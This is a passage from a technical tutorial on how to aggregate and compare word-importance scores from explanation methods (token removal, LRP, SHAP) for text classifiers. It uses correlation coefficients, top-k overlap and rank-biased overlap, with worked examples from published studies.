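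A word that occurs only once and is an anchor gets the highest possible average, 1. For a classifier that detects fake toy reviews, the top ten words for the non-spam class when ranked by average included "narrower", "mouths" and "files". The top ten when ranked by square root included "not", "it" and "the". The two lists had no words in common, although they came from the same model, texts and anchors.

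A further rule, introduced by van der Linden and colleagues, lowers the score of words that matter to many classes. In the notation of Mor and colleagues, the first step is to work out each class's share of a word's importance, and then the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly they are spread:

$$h_c = \frac{G_{\text{sq}}(w,c)}{\sum_{c'} G_{\text{sq}}(w,c')}, \qquad H_w = -\sum_c h_c \log h_c$$

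$$G_{\text{h}}(w,c) = \left(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) G_{\text{sq}}(w,c)$$

$H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. Suppose there are two classes and the entropies cover the whole possible range. A word split evenly between the classes scores zero, a word split 90 to 10 keeps 53% of its score, and a word that matters to only one class keeps all of it. "The" should drop down the list, while a rare word gains little because its count is low. Mor and colleagues found that the correction made little difference for anchors, since most words were anchors for at most one class.

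They therefore proposed another rule, which, with the setting they used, ranks words by twice their share of all anchors minus their share of all non-anchors. A common word that is only occasionally an anchor loses points for all its other occurrences. For the toy reviews, this rule moved "broke" and "waste" up the list, though "not", "but" and "it" stayed in the top ten.

Researchers disagree on which rule is best. In deletion tests, van der Linden and colleagues found that the square root barely beat random word choice and the average did much better, while Mor and colleagues found that the average did worst. The results could differ because van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words present in each text, whereas Mor and colleagues removed the same 20 words from every text, and rare words seldom appear.

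Published scores from a dementia study show the same effect as the invented example. *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) explains the predictions of a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. It lists the ten words with the highest signed averages and the ten with the lowest, along with each word's mean absolute score and number of occurrences. Multiplying these averages by the number of occurrences gives the sums.

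| Rule | Top word among the 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | reach | 0.25 |
| Sum | out | 44 |
| Mean absolute value | okay | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute values | uh | 74 |

"Okay" has one of the lowest signed averages, −0.52, because it counts strongly against the dementia label. Mean absolute values alone would show that the word matters but not in which direction.

### How rare a word may be

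Analysts who average scores usually exclude rare words, but their cutoffs differ. Gholizadeh and Zhou required 20 appearances, and Mor and colleagues required five. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde required at least ten appearances and an average of at least five transcripts, which excludes words that only one speaker repeats many times. They also tried five appearances and three transcripts, and the overall results were similar.

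*Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers* (Jalali, Zhou and Yu, 2023) set the minimum number of appearances for a word at 0.01% of the number of reviews in a later set of Yelp reviews, because the topics differed in size. This is far looser than requiring 20 appearances. For a topic with 10,000 reviews, the minimum is one appearance, which excludes no words.

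A threshold on the number of occurrences can help because an average varies less when it includes more scores. If a word's local scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 scores has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.2 for a single score. A higher threshold should therefore make the global scores more repeatable.

A minimum-count threshold can remove rare words that a model validator is looking for. A chief executive's name might appear in 12 complaints and determine the model's prediction for all of them, but a threshold of 20 would remove it. In the invented example, that threshold would remove every word except "the".

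Averaging can hide such cases even without a threshold. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied the mean absolute value, the default in SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values. Some of the ten practitioners they interviewed said this measure overlooks features that are rare but influential when present. In a model predicting whether people earn at least $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest local scores, because a few people had unusually large losses.

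### What to hold fixed in a comparison

We need to check what other choices differed between the lists before reading a low correlation as disagreement between explanation methods. The Yelp study kept some of these choices the same for all three methods, but not others.

| Choice | What Gholizadeh and Zhou did | Same for all three? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SVM for token removal, CNN for LRP and sensitivity analysis | No |
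| Texts | Bad reviews, with training and evaluation data kept separate | Yes |
| Output | Probability for token removal, probably a raw score for LRP | Probably not |
| Pooling over vector numbers | None for token removal, sum for LRP, sum of squares for sensitivity analysis | No |
| Signs | Kept for token removal and LRP, lost in sensitivity analysis | No |
| Combining occurrences | Average | Yes |
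| Rare words | At least 20 appearances in the evaluation data for the correlations | Yes |

The entry for LRP's output is an inference from Gholizadeh and Zhou's remark that their software could not run LRP on networks with a softmax step, which converts raw scores into probabilities.

An analyst can remove some of these differences. Running token removal on the CNN as well would put all three methods on the same model. Taking absolute values of the local removal and LRP scores before averaging would make them easier to compare with sensitivity analysis scores, which are never negative.

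## How to compute the correlation between two lists of scores

Once an analyst has two lists of global scores for the same classifier, comparing them takes five steps.

1. Keep only the words that both lists score. Filling the gaps with zeros would treat a missing score as a sign that the word is unimportant. Sarpong and Commey also recommend checking that both methods explain the same model output and score the same units, such as whole words, before reading anything into a disagreement.
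2. Apply one frequency threshold, using word counts from a single set of texts, as Gholizadeh and Zhou did. With a separate cutoff for each list, every pair of lists would have a different shared vocabulary.
3. Align the signs, so that a positive score means "towards bad" in both lists. If one list scores words for the "good" class, multiply it by −1, or perfect agreement will come out as −1. If one method has no signs, compare magnitudes.
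4. Choose a coefficient or a measure of overlap, preferably before seeing the results.
5. Attach an interval by resampling documents.

The usual way to do the last step is the bootstrap. The Yelp evaluation data contain 10,058 bad reviews. The analyst draws 10,058 reviews from them at random with replacement, so some reviews appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then averages each method's local scores over this draw and recomputes the correlation. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. The explanation methods don't need to run again, because the local scores stay the same.

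Resampling documents is better than resampling words, because each document contributes scores to many words at once. If one angry review contains "rude", "cold" and "awful", anything odd about that review affects all three scores, and a method that treats the words as independent will give an interval that is too narrow.

The interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the texts. Some explanation methods also use random numbers, so their scores change from run to run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of running SHAP twice on a rejected loan application, with the same model and applicant data. The two runs had none of their top three features in common. An analyst who uses such a method should also repeat the runs. Gholizadeh and Zhou published no intervals for their correlations.

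### Correlation coefficients on ten words

Gholizadeh and Zhou published the ten words that token removal ranked highest in the evaluation data, along with each word's LRP score. This is enough to compute each measure by hand. The ranks below are positions among these ten words, and tied words each get the average of their positions.

| Word | Removal score | LRP score | Removal rank | LRP rank |
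|---|---|---|---|---|
| mediocre | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 6 |
| pathetic | 0.96 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 4 |
| lackluster | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 1 |
| confusing | 0.90 | 0.41 | 4.5 | 10 |
| flavorless | 0.90 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 9 |
| disappointing | 0.89 | 0.85 | 6 | 2 |
| poor | 0.86 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| worse | 0.86 | 0.61 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| shitty | 0.83 | 0.76 | 9.5 | 5 |
| crappy | 0.83 | 0.80 | 9.5 | 3 |

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If word $i$ scores $x_i$ on one list and $y_i$ on the other, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages, then

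$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

For the ten words, $r$ is 0.23. Pearson's coefficient does not depend on the units or overall level of the scores, so doubling every LRP score or adding 5 to each would leave it unchanged. This is useful here because removal scores are changes in probability and LRP scores are shares of an output. However, two lists can correlate perfectly and still contain very different numbers. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* makes this point about measuring instruments, warning that highly correlated measurements are not necessarily interchangeable.

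A few extreme scores can dominate Pearson's coefficient. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* demonstrates this with 100 pairs of unrelated numbers and one added outlier. The coefficient rose as the outlier was moved further from the other points. Lists of word scores are prone to this problem because they typically contain a few large scores and thousands close to zero.

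Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on the ranks instead of the scores. For the ten words it is 0.02. A single outlier has little effect on it, since the highest score gets rank 1 however high it is. However, the same paper found that many outliers together inflated both coefficients. Spearman's coefficient also doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between scores. On the LRP list, "lackluster" scores 0.11 higher than "disappointing" and "shitty" scores 0.01 higher than "mediocre", but each gap counts as one rank.

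An analyst also has to decide whether to rank words by signed score or by magnitude. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) ranks by magnitude and shows two explanations with a Spearman coefficient of 1.00 and a Pearson coefficient of −0.83. Both explanations give every feature the same magnitude, but not always the same sign.

Kendall's coefficient looks at every pair of words and checks whether both lists put them in the same order. Let $c$ be the number of pairs in the same order, $d$ the number in opposite orders, and $e$ and $f$ the numbers of pairs tied on only the first or only the second list. The version that corrects for ties, which software such as *Kendallknight* computes, is

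$$\tau_b = \frac{c - d}{\sqrt{(c+d+e)(c+d+f)}}$$

The ten words form 45 pairs. Of these, 20 are in the same order on both lists, 21 are in opposite orders, three are tied on the removal list only, and one ("poor" and "worse") is tied on both. This gives $\tau_b = -1/\sqrt{44 \times 41} = -0.02$. Without ties, a value of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order and 20% are not, as in the example from *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies*. Kendall's coefficient does not depend on how far apart the two words in a pair are in score or rank.

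### Overlap at the top

People who use these lists often read only the first few words. The simplest way to compare these words is top-$k$ overlap, the number of words that appear in both top-$k$ lists divided by $k$. LRP's top ten words, in order, are "laid", "unfortunate", "lackluster", "disappointing", "crappy", "outrageous", "pathetic", "lacking", "shitty" and "mediocre". Six of these are also in the top ten for token removal, so the overlap is 0.6.

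Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the total number of different words in the two lists. The two top tens share 6 words and contain 14 different words, so their Jaccard similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. When both lists have the same length, an overlap of $o$ gives a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$, so the two measures carry the same information. But a Jaccard value from one study can't be compared directly with an overlap from another, because the same two lists can score differently on each measure.

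The published removal top ten omits "laid", although its removal score of 0.86 is higher than those of "shitty" and "crappy", which are included. Replacing either word with "laid" would leave the overlap at six words but lower Pearson's coefficient to between 0.12 and 0.15.

Both overlap measures ignore the order of words within the top $k$ and everything below it. When $k = 10$, a word in 11th place is treated the same as one in 5,000th place. The result also depends on $k$. For the Yelp lists, the overlap is 0.6 for the top ten but only 0.2 for the top five, where "lackluster" is the only shared word. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore reports overlap at four cutoffs, from the top 5% of features to the top 25%.

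The two lists can have different cutoffs. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), which compares rankings of training documents, also checks whether the top $m$ items on one list are in the top $M$ of the other, where $M$ is larger. A model validator could use this check to tell apart two suspicious names near 8th place on one list when one is around 40th on the other and the other is around 4,000th.

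Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids a single cutoff. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists such as search results. It computes the overlap $A_d$ at every depth $d$ and takes a weighted average that favours the top:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The analyst chooses the persistence $p$, a number between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few ranks. For the two Yelp top tens, the overlap is 0 at depths 1 and 2, 1/3 at depth 3, and 0.6 at depth 10. If we assume it stays at 0.6 beyond depth 10, RBO is 0.37 with $p = 0.9$ and 0.08 with $p = 0.5$. An RBO value therefore means little unless the analyst also reports $p$.

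RBO uses only the rankings, not the scores, so it falls when nearly equivalent words swap places. *Faking feature importance* (2022) describes this problem for correlated features. If one list assigns most of the importance to "crappy" and another assigns it to "shitty", RBO is lower, even though a validator would draw the same conclusion from both lists.

Software often breaks ties by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that such a rule inflates the similarity because it puts tied items in the same order on both lists. They provide versions of RBO that handle ties directly. This problem could affect LRP scores from a CNN with max-pooling, which gives many words a score of exactly zero.

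### Six agreement measures

Krishna and colleagues defined six measures based on what data scientists told them counts as disagreement. Four use the top $k$ features, and the other two use any set of features the user selects. For those two, the values below use the ten words that token removal ranked highest.

| Measure | Definition | Yelp value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that is on both lists | 0.6 | Order and sign |
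| Rank agreement | Share that is on both lists in the same position | 0.2 | Sign and near misses |
| Sign agreement | Share that is on both lists with the same sign | 0.6 | Order |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that is on both lists with the same position and sign | 0.2 | Near misses |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for the selected features | 0.02 | Gaps between scores |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of selected features in the same order | 0.44 | Gaps between scores and ranks |

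Only "lackluster" (third) and "shitty" (ninth) hold the same position in both top tens, so rank agreement is 0.2. Tied pairs count as disagreements in the value for pairwise rank agreement. None of the six measures compares raw scores, because nearly all the data scientists thought raw scores from different methods could not be compared. Krishna and colleagues choose the top $k$ by magnitude, so their lists could include strong words of praise, while the published Yelp lists contain only words that push towards "bad".

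These measures give different values for unrelated lists. Spearman's coefficient averages 0 for random rankings, and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5. Top-$k$ overlap averages $k/V$, where $V$ is the number of features. For the top ten of 5,000 words that is 0.002, so an overlap of 0.6 is far above chance. But Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ on a data set with only seven features, where random lists would have an average overlap of 0.71 and no two lists could have less than 0.6. To account for such differences, Hwang and colleagues compare each measured value with a reference range from randomly perturbed artificial rankings.

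### Why ten words give 0.23 and the vocabulary gives 0.67

Gholizadeh and Zhou report a correlation of 0.67 between removal and LRP scores on the evaluation data, over all words with at least 20 appearances. They do not say which correlation coefficient they used. It is probably Pearson's, the default in most statistical software. A Spearman coefficient of 0.67 would mean something different, because it would depend on how the many words with scores near zero are ranked.

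The gap between 0.67 and 0.23 is probably due mainly to restriction of range. We picked the ten words for their high removal scores, so those scores run only from 0.83 to 1.00. The whole vocabulary also includes neutral words near zero and words of praise, which should score lower still. Both methods can easily separate "pathetic" from "Tuesday", and easy distinctions like this raise the correlation over the whole vocabulary. The correlation among the ten words reflects only how similarly the methods order words that both score as strongly negative.

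Similarly, height and weight correlate well among adults in general, but hardly at all among adults between 180 and 182 centimetres tall.

Researchers who study entrance exams know this problem well. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students solely by an entrance exam. Only those who pass get university grades, so a correlation between exam results and grades leaves out everyone with a low exam score. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it predicts the order of merit among those it selected.

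If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, a correlation of $r$ in the whole group becomes

$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

in the selected group, where $u$ is the standard deviation of the selected group's scores divided by that of the whole group. The removal scores of the ten words have a standard deviation of 0.058. Gholizadeh and Zhou do not give the figure for the vocabulary, but if it were 0.23, $u$ would be 0.25 and the correlation would drop from 0.67 to 0.22. Restriction of range could therefore account for the entire gap.

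Ten words are also too few for a stable coefficient. Removing "lackluster" lowers Pearson's coefficient from 0.23 to 0.03, while removing "crappy" instead raises it to 0.35. The published top ten is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that token removal and LRP are nearly unrelated.

### When a high correlation hides disagreement at the top

Conversely, a high correlation over all features does not show that the top features agree. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medicines or other health supplies went by air rather than by truck or ship. The data had 47 features, most of them yes-or-no indicators of things such as the destination country. Balfaqih and Arief trained each model 100 times on different random splits of the data but, to limit computation, calculated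 global scores (mean absolute SHAP values) for only the first 20 runs. They then averaged each model's scores over those runs and compared the models in pairs. They compared models rather than explanation methods, but the measures work the same way.

Spearman's coefficient over all 47 features was between 0.83 and 0.98 for the 15 pairs of models. The Jaccard similarity of the top five features averaged only 0.44, which is about the value for two lists that share three of their five features. It ranged from 0.11 (one shared feature) to 1.00 (all five). Balfaqih and Arief say the correlations are high because most features have little importance in all the models.

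A short calculation shows how little the top five can affect the coefficient. Take a ranking of 47 features and swap the first five with the next five, so that 1st place trades with 6th, 2nd with 7th, and so on. The two top fives now have nothing in common. Ten features have moved by five places each, and Spearman's coefficient is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 250}{47 \times 2208} = 0.986$$

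where $d_i$ is the number of places that feature $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of features. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, the effect would be too small to see.

Balfaqih and Arief also compared each model's scores across all 190 pairs of these 20 runs. Over all features, the linear model was the most repeatable, with an average Spearman coefficient of 0.917. The two models built from decision trees averaged between 0.76 and 0.79. For the top five features, however, the tree models did best, with average Jaccard similarities of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest. A small neural network averaged only 0.38. The Jaccard similarities varied a lot across pairs, with standard deviations of 0.17, 0.13 and 0.19, respectively.

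The unimportant features also explain the tree models' lower Spearman coefficients. In a single run, dozens of features score close to zero and noise determines their order, which lowers the coefficient even though the leading features stay the same. Averaging over 20 runs removes much of the noise, which probably helps to explain why the comparisons between models gave such high values. In both cases, the coefficient depended mostly on features too unimportant to act on.

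### Similar heatmaps with a correlation near zero

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found the same problem with local scores. They applied six explanation methods to DistilBERT, a small transformer, and to a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. For each text they computed Kendall's coefficient over all the tokens, then averaged it over 500 texts from each of five data sets.

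On DistilBERT, most pairs of methods had average coefficients below 0.3. The exceptions were two pairs in which one method builds on the other, which had averages between 0.39 and 0.60. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both approximate Shapley values, had averages between 0.04 and 0.18. Agreement was often much higher on the BiLSTM. For example, the average for LIME and Integrated Gradients on long film reviews was 0.65 on the BiLSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues got similar results with Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients.

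To see what a low value means for a single text, they then drew heatmaps, which colour each token by its score, for a sentence from a film review that DistilBERT had classified. The heatmaps looked fairly similar, and nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall coefficient was 0.01. In a second example, the methods highlighted visibly different words, and the average was 0.05. On these two texts, the coefficient did not distinguish explanations that look similar to a reader from ones that look different.

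Kendall's coefficient can be low even when two methods agree on the most important tokens, because most pairs don't include those tokens. A sentence of 20 tokens has 190 pairs. Suppose two methods rank the same two tokens first and second but order the other 18 at random. The methods agree on the order of all 37 pairs that include a top token and should agree on about half of the remaining 153, so Kendall's coefficient averages 0.19.

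Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to judge whether attention weights are good explanations. They are also wary of comparing only the top $k$ tokens instead, because it is hard to choose $k$ systematically for different models, tasks and data sets. Two heatmaps are too few to show how often rank correlation is misleading, but the arithmetic applies to any text in which only a few words matter.

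### Which measure to use

If people will read only the top of each list, top-$k$ overlap at several values of $k$ is suitable, or RBO if the order of the first few words matters. Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient describes agreement over the whole vocabulary, and the analyst should report the frequency threshold with it. Pearson's coefficient is suitable when the relative sizes of the scores matter, but the analyst should plot the scores first to check for outliers. If the concern is one particular word, such as a chief executive's name, the analyst should look up its rank and sign on both lists, because one word has little effect on a measure that covers thousands.

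A single measure is rarely enough. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explanation method for correlated features, reports Kendall's coefficient for the full ranking and Jaccard similarity for the top $k$. Reporting the two separately, as it does, is a good default for text classifiers too.

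## Why one method gives similar scores on training and evaluation data

The measures from the previous section can also compare two lists from the same explanation method. In the Yelp study, each method's training and evaluation lists have a correlation between 0.90 and 0.96. We should expect such high values whenever the model stays the same, both sets of texts come from the same source, and every word appears often enough, so they don't show that the scores are right.

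### The expected correlation

If we ran an explanation method on unlimited reviews from one source, the average of word $i$'s local scores would settle at a fixed value, $\mu_i$. We can call this the word's true mean, though it could still be an inaccurate measure of the word's importance to the model.

A real sample contains a limited number of occurrences, $n$. If a word's local scores vary independently with a standard deviation of $s$, its global score is the true mean plus an error:

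$$g_i = \mu_i + e_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(e_i) = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Now take two samples, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ occurrences of each word, and let $t$ be the standard deviation of the true means across words. The two lists share the true means but have unrelated errors, so their covariance is $t^2$. Their variances are $t^2 + s^2/n_1$ and $t^2 + s^2/n_2$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

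$$r = \frac{t^2}{\sqrt{(t^2 + s^2/n_1)(t^2 + s^2/n_2)}}$$

Suppose $t = 0.05$ and $s = 0.10$, so a word's local scores vary twice as much between occurrences as the true means vary between words. With samples of equal size, the formula gives:

| Occurrences of each word in each sample | Variance of the error | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 0.83 |
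| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.96 |

Every row uses the same model and explanation method, and only the amount of text changes. Psychologists use the same formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when they add questions.

The correlation also depends on which words the analyst includes. The true means may be much closer together among the top words. If $t$ is only 0.02, 20 occurrences give a correlation of 0.44 instead of 0.83. Because of this restriction of range, the order of the top ten words can be unstable even when scores across the whole list correlate strongly.

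The formula somewhat overestimates the correlation because it treats all occurrences as independent. Five uses of "awful" in one angry review share a context, so their local scores tend to be similar. Suppose a word's 20 occurrences come from four reviews with five each, and local scores within a review have a correlation of 0.5. The 20 occurrences then carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and the expected correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.625.

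### What a threshold of 20 occurrences does

Gholizadeh and Zhou kept only words that appear at least 20 times in the evaluation data. The training data contain half as many reviews, so a word that barely meets this threshold will appear there about 10 times, though the count will usually vary by chance between 5 and 15. With 10 occurrences in one sample and 20 in the other, the expected correlation is 0.77.

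Most words pass the threshold by a wider margin. In ordinary text, the number of words that appear at least $n$ times roughly halves each time $n$ doubles (Zipf's law), so about half of all words appear only once. If every word had the same count in both samples, the expected correlation over the whole vocabulary would be 0.28. A threshold of 20 would raise it to 0.91, or to 0.87 if one sample were half the size of the other. These figures use the invented values of $t$ and $s$, but the threshold would have a large effect for any method with noisy local scores. A repeatability figure is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold.

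Gholizadeh and Zhou do not say whether they counted a word's appearances in all evaluation reviews or only in the bad ones, from which they took the scores. If they counted appearances in all reviews, a positive word such as "delicious" could pass the threshold while appearing only a few times in bad reviews, and its score would be noisier than one would expect from the threshold.

### When the text changes

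The formula assumes that a word has the same true mean in both samples. This assumption may fail if the samples come from different sources. A classifier trained on restaurant reviews might respond to "cold" differently in reviews of ice cream shops. Similarly, a word may appear in this year's complaints in contexts that were rare last year.

If the true means in the two sources have a correlation of $c$ and the same spread, the expected correlation is $c$ times the earlier value. With $c = 0.7$ and 100 occurrences of each word, it falls from 0.96 to 0.67. Collecting more text would reduce the noise but could not raise it above 0.7.

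To separate these two causes, an analyst can split the evaluation texts into two random halves, score the words in each, and correlate the two lists of scores. The halves come from the same source, so only sampling noise can lower their correlation. If the word counts are similar and the training and evaluation lists agree much less than the two halves do, something other than noise is responsible.

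### Memorised features

Overfitting is another possible cause, but it affects some scores much more than others, depending on whether the explanation method uses the correct labels.

Permutation importance can differ between training and evaluation data because it measures how much a model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are bad, and a model has memorised the label that goes with each review's unique reference number. On the training data, the model makes no errors until we shuffle the numbers, and then it is wrong about half the time, so the reference number gets an importance of about 0.5. New reviews have numbers that the model hasn't memorised, so it is wrong about half the time whether or not we shuffle them, and the importance is about zero.

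Analysts can compute permutation importance on training or held-out data, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Using held-out data can highlight the features that contribute most to the model's ability to generalise. Impurity-based importance, by contrast, is computed from the training data. The documentation's example on random forests, which combine many decision trees, warns that this score can be high even for features that do not predict the outcome, if the model is flexible enough to overfit to them.

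Christoph Molnar, who wrote a standard textbook on explanation methods, gives arguments for computing importance on training data and on unseen data. In the chapter *Feature Importance*, he argues that error estimates from training data are too optimistic, so importance scores based on them can reflect overfitting rather than real importance. His argument for using training data is that the scores show which features the model has learned to rely on, even if those features are useless on new data. A later version of the chapter, *Permutation Feature Importance*, recommends unseen data. It suggests using scores that do not depend on error, such as SHAP importance, to find out which features the model used.

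Overfitting does not always lower the correlation, even for permutation importance. In *PFI*, Dankers generated data with four independent features and trained one well-tuned model and one overfitted model. Importance was the error after shuffling divided by the error before, so a score of 1 meant that shuffling had no effect. For the well-tuned model, the scores ran from 1 to 2.4 on test data and from 1.1 to 4 on training data. Overfitting spread the training scores much further apart but left the features in the same order, which would hardly lower the correlation. The test did not include any irrelevant features, which are the most likely to change rank.

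Token removal, LRP and sensitivity analysis do not use labels, and the model is the same for both sets of reviews. An overfitted model may be more confident on its training texts, which would shrink the removal scores there, but the correlation would not change if every word's score shrank similarly. If the model has wrongly learned to rely on a word, these methods will usually give that word a high score on both sets.

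This happens with SHAP on passenger data from the *Titanic*. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived from age, sex, ticket class and an irrelevant passenger ID. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random draw of the passengers, called its in-bag data. The passengers left out are its out-of-bag data, and serve as unseen data for that tree.

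The ID received a substantial SHAP score on both the in-bag and out-of-bag data. The trees had split on the ID, so it affected their predictions for unseen passengers too, and SHAP correctly measured that effect. The ID did not look important under permutation importance. Loecher then multiplied each passenger's SHAP value by the outcome, 1 for survivors and 0 for the others, before averaging. On out-of-bag data, this removed the ID's spurious importance, because the ID's effects on the predictions were unrelated to who survived.

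Unseen data can still help with SHAP. In a simulation with 5 relevant and 45 irrelevant features, Loecher measured the chance that a relevant feature would outscore an irrelevant one. It was 0.56 with in-bag SHAP scores and 0.73 with out-of-bag scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a correction that shrinks a feature's in-sample SHAP values according to how well they agree with the out-of-sample ones.

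A model validator who has labels can therefore learn more by comparing permutation importance on training and held-out data than by comparing two lists of removal scores. In the Yelp study, comparing the scores from the two sets of reviews is even less informative for LRP and sensitivity analysis, because the CNN had learned from both sets and any words it had memorised could appear on both lists.

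### Training the model again

All these comparisons keep the model fixed. A stricter test is to train the model again and compare the scores. Neural networks usually start training with random weights and process the training texts in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two seeds can produce models that are equally accurate but rely on different words.

We can add this to the formula. Let $t$ now be the spread of the part of the scores that all training runs share, and let $m$ be the spread of the part that is peculiar to one run. If we explain one model on two equally large samples, both lists contain that model's peculiarities. If we explain two separately trained models, they do not:

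$$r_{\text{same model}} = \frac{t^2 + m^2}{t^2 + m^2 + s^2/n}, \qquad r_{\text{retrained}} = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + m^2 + s^2/n}$$

With $t = 0.05$, $s = 0.10$, $m = 0.03$ and 100 occurrences of each word, the correlation is 0.97 for the same model and 0.71 after retraining. With unlimited text, the correlation would rise to 1 for the same model but only to 0.74 after retraining.

The Yelp study provides no estimate of $m$, because Gholizadeh and Zhou trained only one SVM and one CNN. Training the SVM again on the same reviews should give nearly the same model, because SVM training has a single best solution, but training it on a new sample of 10,000 reviews would not. The CNN's training involved more chance. For example, dropout switched off a random 40% of the values after the max-pooling layer at each training step.

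### Text classifiers with different starting weights

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested how much the random starting weights matter. They used four data sets: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, full film reviews and short biographies. Each classifier consisted of a pretrained transformer, called the encoder, with new layers on top. The four encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. For each of the 16 combinations of data set and encoder, they trained two models that differed only in the random starting weights of the new layers.

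The two models gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues scored the tokens in up to 1,000 texts per data set, kept the texts on which both models agreed, and computed the Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens. They also compared a trained model with an untrained one that had the same encoder but random weights in the layers above it. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations.

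| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the text | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing sets of tokens | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would have a similarity of about 0.14, so the trained models agreed far more than they would by chance. A similarity of 0.68 means about 81% of the top tokens are the same, and 0.56 means about 72%. However, similarity varied widely around the average. With Integrated Gradients, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 across the combinations.

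The similarity between the two models' top tokens was also sometimes very low for a single text. One film-review sentence begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both models classified it as positive. The first model's top six tokens included "substance", "coloring" and "movie". The second's included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". They shared only "at" and "yarn", which gives a similarity of 0.20.

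For the three gradient methods, a trained model's scores were nearly as similar to an untrained model's as to another trained model's. Much of the agreement between trained models may therefore come from the encoder they started with, rather than from what they learned about the task. The comparison slightly favours the untrained model because it kept the trained model's encoder exactly, while some of the trained pairs could differ in the encoder's last two layers, which Zafar and colleagues allowed training to change. With KernelSHAP, the similarity was 0.65 between two trained models and 0.29 between a trained and an untrained one.

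### LRP on two hundred versions of a classifier

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) applied LRP to many more training runs of a classifier that tells French opinion articles from news. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French transformer, on the same 8,000 articles with 200 different seeds. The seed set the starting weights of the new layers, the order of the articles and the units that dropout switched off. The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%.

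Bogaert and colleagues then took two short news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens, and correlated the LRP scores from different models. Over all 200 models, the Pearson correlation was 0.15 for the first text (95% interval 0.09 to 0.21) and 0.39 for the second (0.34 to 0.45). The correlations changed little in smaller groups of models with similar or high accuracy, ranging from 0.12 to 0.18 for the first text and from 0.34 to 0.47 for the second.

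A reader could see the differences. For example, three models correctly classified an article about a parliamentary motion, but two emphasised punctuation and conjunctions while the third emphasised nouns such as the words for "parties" and "government".

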